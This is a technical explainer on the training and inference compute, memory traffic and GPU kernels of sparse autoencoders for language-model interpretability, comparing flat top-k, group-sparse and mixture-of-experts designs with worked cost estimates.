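# The compute cost of group-sparse and mixture-of-experts sparse autoencoders

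## Sparse autoencoders and how their cost is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can understand. The language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The vector's length, d, is 768 for GPT-2 small and several thousand for most models in use now.

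A single number in an activation vector means little on its own because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the d-dimensional space, with the directions only nearly perpendicular. An SAE learns a large dictionary of such directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes using an SAE on a Qwen3 model that was prompted in English but switched to Chinese during its answer. The team ranked the SAE's features by strength and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing that feature during generation prevented the switch.

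### Why the dictionaries are so large

The main argument for using millions of features is that smaller dictionaries miss some of what the model represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but even in the largest SAE the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

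Most of the missing concepts were missing because they were rare in the training text. A dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept once the concept's frequency came near one divided by the number of live features, those that still activate on some input (about 12 million of the 34 million). By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues note that a concept without its own feature can still be represented by others in combination. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York State together pick out New York City. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger models in the GPT-4 family also need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. They trained an SAE with 16 million features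 on GPT-4 itself, using 40 billion tokens.

Training compute for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) grows faster than its width, because compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps, and wider SAEs need more steps. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as roughly the 0.65 power of the width. Total compute therefore grows as about the 1.65 power, so doubling the number of features takes a little over three times the compute. The researchers expect this exponent to break down eventually, because the amount of data per feature would otherwise keep shrinking. If each feature instead has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data, compute grows as the square of the width.

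Much useful work uses SAEs far smaller than this. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* use the plain flat design, with 32,000 to 128,000 features for activation vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Using groups or experts to reduce compute matters mainly for much larger SAEs, where the flat design requires a very large amount of it.

### The flat top-k autoencoder

A flat top-k SAE scores every feature separately and keeps the k highest scores. For an activation vector x it computes, in order:

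u = W_enc (x − b_pre)

z = TopK(u)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder W_enc is a matrix with M rows and d columns, one row per feature, and M is the width of the SAE. Multiplying it by the input, after subtracting a learned offset b_pre, gives the M pre-activations u, which are the features' raw scores. TopK leaves the k largest scores as they are and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec has d rows and M columns, and each column is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of k directions, each weighted by its score, plus the offset. Training adjusts all of these parameters to shrink the squared reconstruction error:

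L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The loss doesn't need a sparsity term, because the selection step enforces sparsity. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet used an older method that penalizes total activation instead of fixing k, but their encoder does the same amount of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues add a second loss term to revive dead features, which are those that have stopped activating. This term reuses scores the encoder has already computed, so it adds only about 10% to the compute.

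One invented SAE will serve for the worked numbers from here on. It is illustrative and matches no published model exactly:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the activation vector, d | 8,192 |
| Width, M | 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million features |
| Active features, k | 64 |
| Batch | 8,192 activations |
| Number format | 16 bits, or 2 bytes per number |

Scoring one feature means multiplying d pairs of numbers and adding the results, which takes about 2d floating-point operations (FLOPs). Scoring all M features for a single activation takes about 2Md FLOPs. With M = 16.8 million and d = 8,192, that is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.

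The decoder needs far less compute than the encoder because only 64 entries of z are nonzero. Only the corresponding 64 columns of W_dec contribute, so the sum takes 2kd, or about 10⁶, FLOPs. The encoder takes M/k, or 262,144, times as many. Reaching the decoder's lower figure requires a sparse kernel, a GPU routine that processes only the active features' columns of the dictionary. An ordinary matrix product would multiply all 16.8 million entries of z, nearly all of them zero, and would take as many FLOPs as the encoder.

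So almost all of the compute in the forward pass goes into selecting which 64 features to use, and any design that uses less compute has to reduce the compute spent on that selection.

### Groups and experts

A group, which some papers call a block, is a set of b features that the SAE selects or drops together, so G groups give a width of M = bG. The reason for grouping features is that some concepts seem to occupy several dimensions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show that the months of the year lie on a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. If only one feature may fire for each point on a ring, every feature covers a short arc, and their lower bound on the number of features doubles each time the permitted error halves. A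 flat SAE with k = 64 could avoid this, because two features firing together would cover the whole plane of the ring, but in practice it often splits the concept among many features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known shapes such as circles and spheres, and found that single groups recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while a flat top-k SAE recovered about 53%. On real activations from vision models, the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. To select groups, the SAE keeps the few with the longest score vectors, a rule that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes as ordinary top-k "but over blocks, not latents". In this form the SAE still computes all M scores before it drops any group, so grouping alone does not reduce the encoder's compute below 2Md.

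An expert is a smaller autoencoder inside a larger one, with its own encoder, decoder and share of the features. A router, which is a small learned layer, scores the N experts for each activation and selects which of them process it. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) adapted this arrangement, called mixture of experts, from large language models to SAEs. Its Switch SAE sends each activation to exactly one expert. If the M features are divided evenly, each activation is multiplied by M/N encoder rows instead of M, which reduces computation in the encoder, the step that takes the most compute. The drawback is that the router selects an expert before any of that expert's features have been scored. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reduces this problem by activating several experts and running one top-k across all of their features.

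Some terms are easy to misread. Despite its name, *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) is unrelated to group-sparse SAEs. Researchers usually train one SAE for each layer of a language model. *Group-SAE* groups neighbouring layers with similar activations and trains one ordinary flat SAE per group, which cuts training compute by up to half. "Mixture of experts" can also describe the language model under study rather than the SAE. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, covers two mixture-of-experts language models but uses only flat SAEs. In papers on group-sparse SAEs, k often counts groups rather than features, so k = 64 with groups of four features leaves 256 features active, compared with 64 in a flat SAE.

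### The six computations of a training step

Running an SAE takes a forward pass, and training it also takes a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each parameter. Mudide and colleagues list six major computations in a training step. If the software does all six with dense matrix products, each takes about 2Md FLOPs per activation.

| Computation | What it produces | What it needs when k features are active |
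|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | All M pre-activations | The whole encoder |
| Decoder forward pass | The reconstruction x̂ | k decoder columns |
| Decoder gradient | The change to make in W_dec | k decoder columns |
| Latent gradient | The loss's sensitivity to each feature's activation | k values |
| Encoder gradient | The change to make in W_enc | k encoder rows |
| Pre-bias gradient | The change to make in b_pre | k encoder rows, or one product for the whole batch |

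The gradients are sparse for the same reason as the decoder. A feature that was not selected contributed nothing to x̂, and a tiny change in its score would not change that, so its gradient is zero. The encoder forward pass cannot skip features in this way, because the SAE must score every feature before it can select which ones to keep.

Six dense computations take 12Md FLOPs in total, about 1.6 × 10¹² per activation in the running example. Sparse kernels reduce five of the six to almost nothing, leaving the 2Md FLOPs of the encoder forward pass. Gao and colleagues therefore give a sixfold saving as the theoretical limit for their kernels. Consistent with this, they found that the encoder forward pass took up much of the remaining compute once the kernels were in place.

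Published FLOP counts follow different conventions, which can make comparisons between papers misleading. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives d(M + k) operations per token for a flat top-k SAE. This formula covers only the forward pass, assumes a sparse decoder, and counts each multiplication and its addition as one operation. Mudide and colleagues estimate training compute with a standard rule of thumb, six FLOPs per active parameter per activation, and treat all 2Md parameters of the flat SAE as active. For the running example, the first formula gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ and the second 1.6 × 10¹², about twelve times as many. The second count includes dense decoding and dense gradients, which sparse kernels would avoid. The discrepancy mostly cancels in the ratio of two designs' counts if both use the same convention and the encoder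 dominates both, but not if the counts come from papers with different conventions.

A Switch SAE can be compared with a flat SAE at equal FLOPs or at equal width, and results from one comparison cannot be used in place of results from the other. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both SAEs use the same amount of arithmetic per activation, so a Switch SAE with N experts can have N times as many features. In a width-matched comparison, both have the same number of features, and the Switch SAE uses about 1/N as much arithmetic.

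All of these counts leave out the compute needed to run the language model over the training text and produce the activations. Ghilardi and colleagues count that compute separately because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the SAE, so grouping or routing features doesn't reduce it.

### Arithmetic, memory held and memory traffic

FLOPs measure the arithmetic an SAE does, but not the memory it occupies while running or the data moved between the GPU's main memory and its arithmetic units. A design that reduces one of these three may leave the others unchanged or increase them.

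The encoder and decoder of the running example have about 137 billion numbers each, or 275 billion in total, which makes this SAE larger than many language models. At two bytes per number, each matrix takes 275 gigabytes. Training needs more memory for the gradients and for the two running averages per parameter that Adam, the usual optimizer, maintains. The pre-activations take another 275 gigabytes if the software stores them all at once, because each of the 8,192 activations has 16.8 million scores. This matches the encoder's size only because the example's batch size happens to equal d. About half a million scores remain after selection, and they fit in one megabyte, with a little extra to record which features they belong to. Gao and colleagues also found that the pre-activations made up much of the memory in their runs, and they split their 16-million-feature SAE 512 ways across GPUs.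 Sparse kernels don't reduce the memory for pre-activations, because the scores have to exist before the selection can discard them.

Memory traffic is easier to overlook because some of the heaviest traffic involves no FLOPs. Selection is mostly comparisons, and neither FLOP formula above includes it. But if the encoder writes its scores to main memory and the selection step reads them back, this moves 550 gigabytes per batch, twice the size of the encoder matrix.

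Decoding a batch of 8,192 activations takes 1/262,144 as many FLOPs as the encoder's forward pass, but reads up to 1/32 as many bytes of weights. The encoder can, at best, read its 275 gigabytes of weights once per batch and use each weight for all 8,192 activations, which comes to about 8,000 FLOPs per byte. In the decoder, each activation has its own 64 features, whose columns take up one megabyte, so a batch reads up to 8.6 gigabytes and does about one FLOP per byte.

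How much that matters depends on the hardware and the encoder. Suppose a GPU performs 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte, which is plausible for recent chips. Arithmetic then limits the encoder and memory traffic limits the decoder, and the decode takes roughly 1/900 of the encoder's time, which is still small enough to ignore. A Switch SAE with 128 experts divides the encoder's arithmetic by 128. If the router spreads the batch evenly, each expert receives 64 activations, so the encoder does only about 64 FLOPs per byte of weights and memory traffic limits it too. Because the GPU still has to read all 275 gigabytes of encoder weights for the batch, the encoder's time falls only about 27-fold, and the same decode takes about 1/32 of it.

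## Sparse decoding kernels

The decoder's low FLOP count depends on skipping the inactive features, which an ordinary dense product doesn't do.

### Gathering the active rows

A sparse kernel works from two short lists instead of the mostly zero vector z: the indices of the k active features and their scores. For each activation it goes through four steps:

1. Read the next index and score from the lists.
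2. Read that feature's direction from the dictionary.
3. Multiply the direction by the score and add it to a running total.
4. After the k-th feature, add the offset b_pre and write the total to memory.

Step 2 is a gather, a read from scattered addresses, and its speed depends on how the dictionary is stored in memory. Software normally stores a matrix row by row. W_dec has one column per feature, so each of the 8,192 numbers in a direction would sit 16.8 million places from the next. GPUs fetch memory in pieces of 32 bytes or more, so reading each two-byte number would also fetch at least 30 unneeded bytes. Gao and colleagues avoid this by storing the decoder transposed, so that each direction occupies one row, a continuous run of 16 kilobytes in the running example.

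Simple gather code copies all the selected rows into a temporary array before adding them up. For one batch of the running example, that array would take 8.6 gigabytes. A fused kernel, which does several steps in one pass, keeps the running total on the chip and never writes the array.

The gather isn't always faster than the dense product. *Speeding up JumpReLU SAE inference with custom Triton* describes a sparse decoder for JumpReLU SAEs, which keep every feature whose score passes a learned threshold, so the number of active features varies. The tests ran on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with 65,536 features, activation vectors of length 768 and batches of 32. The dense product reads all 65,536 rows once and uses them for the whole batch, while the gather reads a separate set of rows for each vector. If memory traffic determines how long both take, the gather's speedup should roughly equal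 the number of rows the dense product reads divided by the number the gather reads. The ratios below are calculated from the test settings.

| Active features per activation | Rows the gather reads per batch | Dense rows ÷ gathered rows | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 128 | 25.5 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 32 | 12.8 |
| 256 | 8,192 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

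The prediction is close near the crossover but far too high at the top of the range, where the gather reads so little data that fixed overheads probably take most of its time.

Larger batches move the crossover because arithmetic, rather than memory traffic, then limits the dense product. On the GPU assumed earlier, which performs 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch a byte, the gather is faster when fewer than about one feature in 300 is active. This estimate ignores the GPU's cache, which speeds up the gather when several activations need the same row. The running example has one active feature in 262,144, so the gather is clearly faster. A flat SAE with 4,096 features and 64 active would run faster with the dense product.

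Making the two lists also takes time. With 64 active features, the RTX 4090 kernel ran 12.8 times as fast as the dense product when the lists already existed, but only 1.9 times as fast when it had to find the nonzero entries first. Much of the delay came from the CPU waiting for the GPU to count the active features before reserving memory for them. Reserving a fixed number of slots per activation raised the speedup to 7.0 times, but risked silently dropping features when an activation had more of them than slots. Checking for dropped features brought the wait back and cut the speedup to 2.5 times. Top-k SAEs mostly avoid this problem because the selection step always produces k indices and k scores.

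The same post reports "end-to-end" speedups of 2 to 23 times on five published SAEs after replacing only the decoder step. Those figures probably describe the decoder alone. The encoder and decoder products in a forward pass are the same size, so if both run at similar speeds, removing one entirely would only double the overall speed.

### Scattering the gradients

Write g = 2(x̂ − x) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction. For an active feature i with score z_i, decoder direction w_i and encoder row e_i, the backward pass computes:

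latent gradient: δ_i = w_i · g

decoder gradient for w_i: z_i g

encoder gradient for e_i: δ_i (x − b_pre)

All three gradients are zero for an inactive feature. To compute the latent gradient, the kernel performs another gather, reading k decoder directions and taking the dot product of each with g. For the other two gradients, it performs a scatter, the reverse operation. Each activation produces k vectors, and the kernel adds each one to the matching row of a gradient matrix that the whole batch shares.

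Threads processing different activations can safely read the same row at the same time, but they can't safely add to it simultaneously. Two threads might both read the old value and add their own contributions, and whichever wrote last would erase the other's. GPUs prevent this with atomic additions, which apply updates to the same address one at a time. This is slow when many activations share a feature, because thousands of threads that could have worked in parallel wait to update one row.

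Some features fire much more often than others, which makes collisions more likely. If all features were equally common, collisions would be rare in the running example, since a batch makes 524,288 selections among 16.8 million features. In SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequent features tracked a token's position in the text, and that one of them fired on about 40% of tokens. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, a feature like that would send about 3,300 additions to the same row. Sorting the selections by feature before the scatter lets one part of the GPU add up each row's contributions and write them once, but the sort itself takes time.

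### The kernels of Gao and colleagues and the sixfold limit

Gao and colleagues use two kernels for almost all of this. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and they use it for the decoder forward pass, the decoder gradient and the encoder gradient. MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes only the entries at given positions, as the latent gradient requires. *torchsparsegradutils*, an open PyTorch extension, applies the same idea to sparse matrices in general. According to its source code, the gradients keep the original matrix's pattern of nonzeros.

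The pre-bias gradient needs no sparse kernel. Since b_pre is the same for every activation, the software can add up the values of δ over the whole batch and multiply the total by the encoder once. The compute per activation falls by a factor of B, the batch size.

The limit on the total saving follows from the six equal computations of a training step. Let C = 2Md be the cost of each when dense. The encoder forward pass stays at C, four others fall to Ck/M, and the pre-bias gradient falls to C/B. The saving is therefore

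6C / (C + 4Ck/M + C/B) = 6 / (1 + 4k/M + 1/B)

For the running example this comes to 5.999. Even kernels that took no time would only raise it to 6, because the encoder forward pass would remain. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a program left unimproved limits its overall speedup.

The saving in time is smaller because the six computations leave out the optimizer. Adam keeps updating a feature's parameters from its running averages even when the feature hasn't fired, so in its standard form it reads and rewrites all 275 billion parameters and both averages at every step. At two bytes per number, that moves about 3.9 terabytes, which would take roughly half as long as the encoder forward pass on the assumed GPU. Counting the optimizer and the memory traffic of the other computations reduces the saving to about 4.2. Larger batches spread the optimizer's time over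 more activations. With 131,072 activations per batch, which Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the saving returns to about 5.8.

Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than their optimized one at the largest scales, but they don't give speedup or memory figures for individual kernels. The slowdown can exceed a factor of six because the comparison covers all of their systems work, including how they split the SAE across GPUs and additional fused kernels that reduce memory traffic.

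T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels* gives more detailed timings, for a dictionary of 65,536 features and activation vectors of length 2,304. Its baseline is compiled PyTorch code that already skips zeros by gathering, so the comparison measures only the gain from the fused kernel. A training step took 8.8 milliseconds with the compiled code and 5.6 with the fused kernel when 32 features were active, and 18.9 and 8.0 milliseconds when 128 were active. Peak memory was about 2.9 gibibytes in every case.

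The fused kernel did save memory on HierarchicalTopK, a harder variant that computes the loss at every number of active features up to k. At k = 128, the compiled code needed 19.8 gibibytes, while the fused kernel still needed 2.9.

T-Tech's three timings for the ordinary top-k kernel lie almost exactly on a line of 4.8 milliseconds plus 0.025 milliseconds per active feature. At k = 64, about three quarters of the time therefore did not depend on the number of active features. Work that grows with the width of the dictionary, such as filling a full-size gradient matrix with zeros before the scatter, would explain this fixed cost.

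Because the decoder and gradients now take so little compute, the encoder is the obvious next part to speed up. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried product keys, a design that replaces the encoder with two much smaller ones whose scores combine in pairs. A width of 16.8 million would need two encoders of 4,096 rows each. The group used this design to train transcoders on SmolLM 2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Some product-key models had four times as many features as a standard one and still trained faster. The largest took longer to train than standard models that reconstructed better, partly because memory limits forced smaller batches. Results also varied between layers, and EleutherAI was unsure whether the design was worth using.

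### Decoding by group

Grouping shortens the index lists because one index can locate all b rows of a group if they are adjacent in memory. An SAE with 64 active features in 16 groups of four needs 16 indices per activation instead of 64. For a batch of the running example, this shrinks the index list from 2 megabytes to half a megabyte.

This saves very little time, because the kernel still reads the same 8.6 gigabytes of rows. Each row in the example is also long enough to read efficiently by itself, so placing four together adds little. The shorter list helps more in the backward pass, where a kernel that sorts selections before the scatter has a quarter as many to sort. If an SAE keeps 64 groups of four rather than 64 features, it reads four times as many rows as the flat SAE, and the extra reads take more time than the shorter list can save.

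Groups could in principle bring a larger benefit by letting the decoder use the GPU's matrix units, which supply most of a modern GPU's arithmetic. However, these units work on small tiles of numbers, typically about 16 on a side. Decoding one group of four for one activation multiplies a 1-by-4 list of scores by four dictionary rows. The scores fill one of the tile's 16 rows and four of its 16 columns, so only 1/64 of the multiplications are useful. With groups of two, the fraction is 1/128. PyTorch's block-sparse routines for GPUs accept only blocks with sides of at least 16, so small groups need padding or a custom kernel.

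Collecting all the activations that selected the same group would fill the tile in the first direction only if there were enough of them. The running example with groups of four has 4.2 million groups and makes 131,072 group selections per batch, an average of one for every 32 groups, so nearly all the tiles would stay almost empty. The loss is small because memory traffic limits this decoder anyway, and the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units can keep up with one FLOP per byte. Small groups should therefore decode about as fast as a flat SAE with the same number of active features.

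Large groups could allow a faster kernel. *bsf_070926* (2026) is a group-sparse SAE for the language model Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 groups of 64 features and 16 groups active at a time. One feature in 256 is active, which is dense enough that a plain gather would be no faster than the dense product on the assumed GPU. But only 362 groups ever fire, so a batch of 8,192 activations would give each of them about 362 activations on average. Multiplying a 362-by-64 matrix of scores by the group's 64 rows fills the tiles well, so a kernel that processes each group's activations together could run at nearly the matrix units' full speed and still skip 255/256 of the arithmetic.

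### Decoding by expert

In a Switch SAE, all activations routed to one expert use features from the same small decoder. The software can therefore run a dense product inside each expert. This multiplies by some zeros but reads each decoder row only once for all of that expert's activations. The dense product also sums the decoder gradient internally, so no writes collide.

Let E = M/N be the number of features in an expert, and n the number of activations it receives. The gather reads nk rows and the dense product reads E, so the dense product needs E ≤ nk to compete on memory traffic. It also does E/k times as much arithmetic as the gather, and the assumed GPU can afford up to 300 times as much. Both conditions hold when

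E ≤ k × min(n, 300)

In the running example with 128 experts, each expert has 131,072 features and receives 64 activations. With k = 64, the limit is 4,096 features, so the gather reads 1/32 as much as the dense product. Adding experts doesn't help the dense product, since the features per expert (E) and activations per expert (n) shrink in proportion. At a width of 16.8 million, with an even split, the batch would need at least 262,144 activations for the dense product to read as little as the gather.

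Narrower SAEs reach the crossover easily. With 65,536 features in 16 experts and a batch of 8,192, each expert has 4,096 features and receives 512 activations. The limit is then 19,200 features, and the dense product should be between four and five times as fast as a gather that doesn't benefit from the cache. Researchers may therefore be able to test Switch SAEs at modest widths without writing sparse kernels, but their timings wouldn't apply to dictionaries with millions of features.

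### What open implementations do

SAELens, a library for training and running SAEs, used dense decoding by default in the versions whose decoders are documented, so it multiplied by zeros. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* (2025) release notes, version 6.13.0 added optional sparse decoding for top-k SAEs in October 2025. The developers left it off by default "until we can improve performance". The option uses PyTorch's general-purpose sparse product, which was only 1.4 times as fast as the dense one in the RTX 4090 tests, mainly because converting z to PyTorch's sparse format took so long. In those tests, SAELens's JumpReLU code also used a dense decoder product.

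EleutherAI's sparsify library trains top-k SAEs using roughly the recipe of Gao and colleagues. The encoder from the product-key experiments, in a branch of sparsify, outputs k scores and k indices for each activation. A gathering decoder takes these lists directly, whereas a dense decoder would first have to expand them into a vector of length M. The library's description, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, gives no decoder timings.

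For the block-sparse featurizers from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel and colleagues write the decoder as one product, x̂ = zD, where z covers every group and is zero for those not selected. Code that follows the equation literally multiplies by those zeros, but a gather over the active groups gives the same answer without those multiplications.

*Flash-SAE* (Potenza, 2026), a smaller project, offers sparse kernels to replace standard PyTorch code and reports a 13.6-fold speedup and 97% less memory use. Both figures are for the decoder, so they don't translate into a similar gain for a full training step.

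Timings of whole training steps suggest how much time a better decoder could save. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire used SAELens 6.46.1 on one H100, a data-centre GPU, with activation vectors of length 2,304 and batches of 4,096. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer averages, a step took 0.127 seconds at 262,144 features, 0.255 at 524,288 and 0.384 at 786,432. Six dense products at 262,144 features take about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which an H100 could do in 0.03 seconds at its peak 16-bit rate. At that rate, removing five of them would shorten the step by about a fifth. The products usually run more slowly, which would make the saving larger.

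## Scoring and selecting groups

Group top-k is the usual way to choose which groups stay active. For each activation x, the SAE goes through four steps:

1. Multiply x by the encoder rows of all G groups, which gives each group g a vector p_g of b scores.
2. Compute each vector's length, or norm, ‖p_g‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared scores.
3. Keep the s groups with the largest norms.
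4. Set the scores of every other group to zero.

The decoder then adds up the sb directions that remain, each weighted by its score. Suppose one group of two has scores of 3 and 4, and another has scores of 4.5 and 0. The first group is selected over the second because its norm is 5 and the second's is 4.5, even though the second has the highest single score.

Norms are suitable for selecting groups because each group represents a whole subspace, which many different sets of b directions can describe. Rotating a group's directions within the subspace changes the individual scores but not the norm or the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues also allow negative scores. If scores had to be positive, a group could represent only points in the wedge of its subspace between its directions.

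### The block-sparse featurizers and SASA

The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues come in three versions. Write D_g for the b-by-d matrix whose rows are group g's decoder directions, E_g for its encoder rows and c_g for a learned offset. All three share the same decoder and differ in how they produce the scores z:

Vanilla: p_g = E_g x + c_g, z = GroupTopK(p)

Grassmannian: p_g = γ D_g x with D_g D_gᵀ = I, z = GroupTopK(p)

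Group lasso: p_g = E_g x + c_g, z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖p_g‖, 0) p_g

The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately, so doubling a group's encoder rows and halving its decoder directions gives the same reconstruction but causes the group to be selected more often. Fel and colleagues prevent this by capping the size of each group's decoder weights.

In the Grassmannian version, the directions within a group are perpendicular and have length one, which training has to restore from time to time. The encoder reuses these directions with a single learned scale γ. Apart from γ, ‖p_g‖² is therefore the amount by which group g would reduce the squared error if it were the only active group. Group top-k picks the s groups that would each reduce the error most on their own. These aren't always the best set of s groups, since two overlapping groups can both score highly for the same part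 of x.

The group lasso version compares each group's norm with a learned threshold θ_g for that group, instead of ranking the groups. It sets a group to zero if its norm is below the threshold, and otherwise shrinks the norm by the threshold. A penalty on the sum of the norms keeps the number of active groups down. That number varies between activations, so the decoder has the same problem with variable-length lists as the JumpReLU kernel.

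Dalili and Mahdavi call their design a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA, and define its gate as

T(x) = the set T of s groups that maximizes Σ_{g∈T} ‖p_g‖

The gate is ordinary group top-k, because the sum is largest when T contains the s groups with the largest norms. This avoids a search over every possible set of s groups, which would be infeasible at any useful width. SASA differs from the vanilla featurizer mainly in training, where a penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

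### The cost of scoring every group

The SAE has to score every group before it drops any, because a group's norm depends on all b of its scores, and the scores of one group don't limit those of another. Dalili and Mahdavi's pseudocode computes p_g for every group before it applies the gate.

The encoder therefore takes 2Gbd FLOPs per activation in all four designs. The Grassmannian version stores fewer parameters but still multiplies x by all Gb rows.

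Whether that is more than a flat SAE needs depends on what the comparison holds fixed. For the running example, with groups of four:

| Design | Groups | Features | Encoder FLOPs per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | 16.8 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Grouped, same number of features | 4.2 million | 16.8 million | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Grouped, one group for each flat feature | 16.8 million | 67.1 million | 1.1 × 10¹² |

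At equal width, the grouped and flat encoders use the same compute. If each flat feature and each group represented one concept, covering the same concepts with groups would take b times as much compute. But flat SAEs often spread one concept over several features, so the last row overstates the compute needed for some concepts. If a concept is spread over f flat features or r groups on average, covering the same concepts with groups takes br/f times the flat encoder's compute. With groups of four (b = 4) and one group per concept (r = 1), grouping saves compute only if f is above four.

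Dalili and Mahdavi give one case where f is far above that. A standard SAE on GPT-2 used 9 features for days of the week, 16 for months and 10 for years, 35 in all. In their own SAE, a single group of six features responded to all of these and to seasons. Calendar terms are a favourable example because researchers already knew they form circles.

A broader check in the same paper gives a smaller number. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered similar decoder directions in standard SAEs, then divided the number of features in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B, so a well-fitted group could replace a typical cluster with about half as many features. These medians exclude clusters of three or fewer features, where grouping can save less.

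The encoder also scores groups that are never selected. In the group-sparse SAE for Qwen3-8B, only 362 of 4,096 groups ever fire, so 91% of the encoder's arithmetic goes to scoring the rest. Deleting the unused groups after training would save this compute at inference but not during training.

Both research teams add a loss term to revive dead groups, but the two terms require quite different amounts of compute. Fel and colleagues train the s groups that scored just below the selected ones to reconstruct the remaining error, x − x̂. The encoder has already scored these groups, so the extra work is a second selection and a small decode. SASA instead feeds the remaining error back through the encoder rows of every dead group. If 30% of the groups are dead, this adds 30% to the compute for the encoder's forward pass, and the extra compute disappears only as the groups become active again.

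### Norms and ranking

Squaring and adding up a group's scores takes about 2b FLOPs, compared with 2bd to compute the scores. Computing the norms therefore adds about 1/d to the encoder's arithmetic, or 1/8,192 in the running example. The software can skip the square root because squared norms rank the groups in the same order.

Selection then ranks G norms instead of Gb scores. With groups of four, that means 4.2 million values per activation instead of 16.8 million. Simple code doesn't benefit from this, because it writes all the scores to main memory and reads them back to compute the norms. That moves 550 gigabytes per batch, the same as in the flat SAE, plus 137 gigabytes to write and read the norms.

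A kernel could avoid most of this traffic by computing the norms inside the encoder product. A GPU computes a large matrix product in tiles, each covering perhaps 128 activations and 128 features, and keeps a tile's results on the chip until the tile is finished. If the b encoder rows of each group are adjacent and b = 4, each tile contains 32 complete groups. The kernel can then square and sum the scores on the chip and write out 32 norms per activation instead of 128 scores.

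That leaves only the 137 gigabytes for the norms. On the GPU assumed earlier, the encoder's arithmetic takes as long as moving about 7.5 terabytes, so cutting the traffic from 550 to 137 gigabytes saves about 5% of the time the encoder product takes. Groups of three don't divide evenly into a tile 128 features wide, but a tile 96 features wide would work. Groups padded to four would also fit, but the padding would add a third to the encoder's arithmetic, far more than the kernel saves.

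The norms determine which groups are selected, but the decoder also needs the individual scores within those groups, which the kernel has discarded. Recomputing them with 16 groups of four takes 2sbd, or about 10⁶, FLOPs per activation, the same as the decoder. Alternatively, each part of the GPU can keep a shortlist of the s groups with the largest norms it has processed, along with their scores. The shortlists are merged at the end, so the full list of norms never reaches main memory.

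A flat SAE could use the same shortlist method to find its k largest scores, so both designs can get most of the reduction in traffic. Grouping does not change the 2Gbd FLOPs, which are the largest part of the compute.

### What groups recover in vision models

Group top-k doesn't reduce the encoder's compute at equal width, so the reason to use it would have to be better features. In the synthetic test described earlier, Fel and colleagues placed 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half straight lines and half curved shapes of seven kinds. Each data point was the sum of points on four randomly chosen factors. For each factor, they found the group whose firing best predicted the factor's presence, then measured R², the share of the factor's variance that this one group reconstructed.

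The groups scored 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 of a method that was given the true subspaces. The flat top-k SAE scored only 0.53, even though the test let it use as many of its best-fitting features as the factor had dimensions. These scores are for the best of many settings tried for each design, on data that match the groups' assumptions.

Real activations have no known answer to check against. Fel and colleagues trained 288 SAEs on activations from DINOv3, a vision model with activation vectors of length 768. They varied the number of groups from 4,096 to 32,768, the group size from 1 to 32 and the number of active groups from 8 to 64. Reconstruction improved whenever they increased any of the three, so they couldn't use reconstruction to choose the best group size.

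They therefore counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the list of active groups, their scores, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Grouping saves the most bits on the list. Naming 16 active groups out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, whereas naming 48 separate features out of 98,304 takes about 593. Larger groups need more bits for their scores, which eventually cancels the saving.

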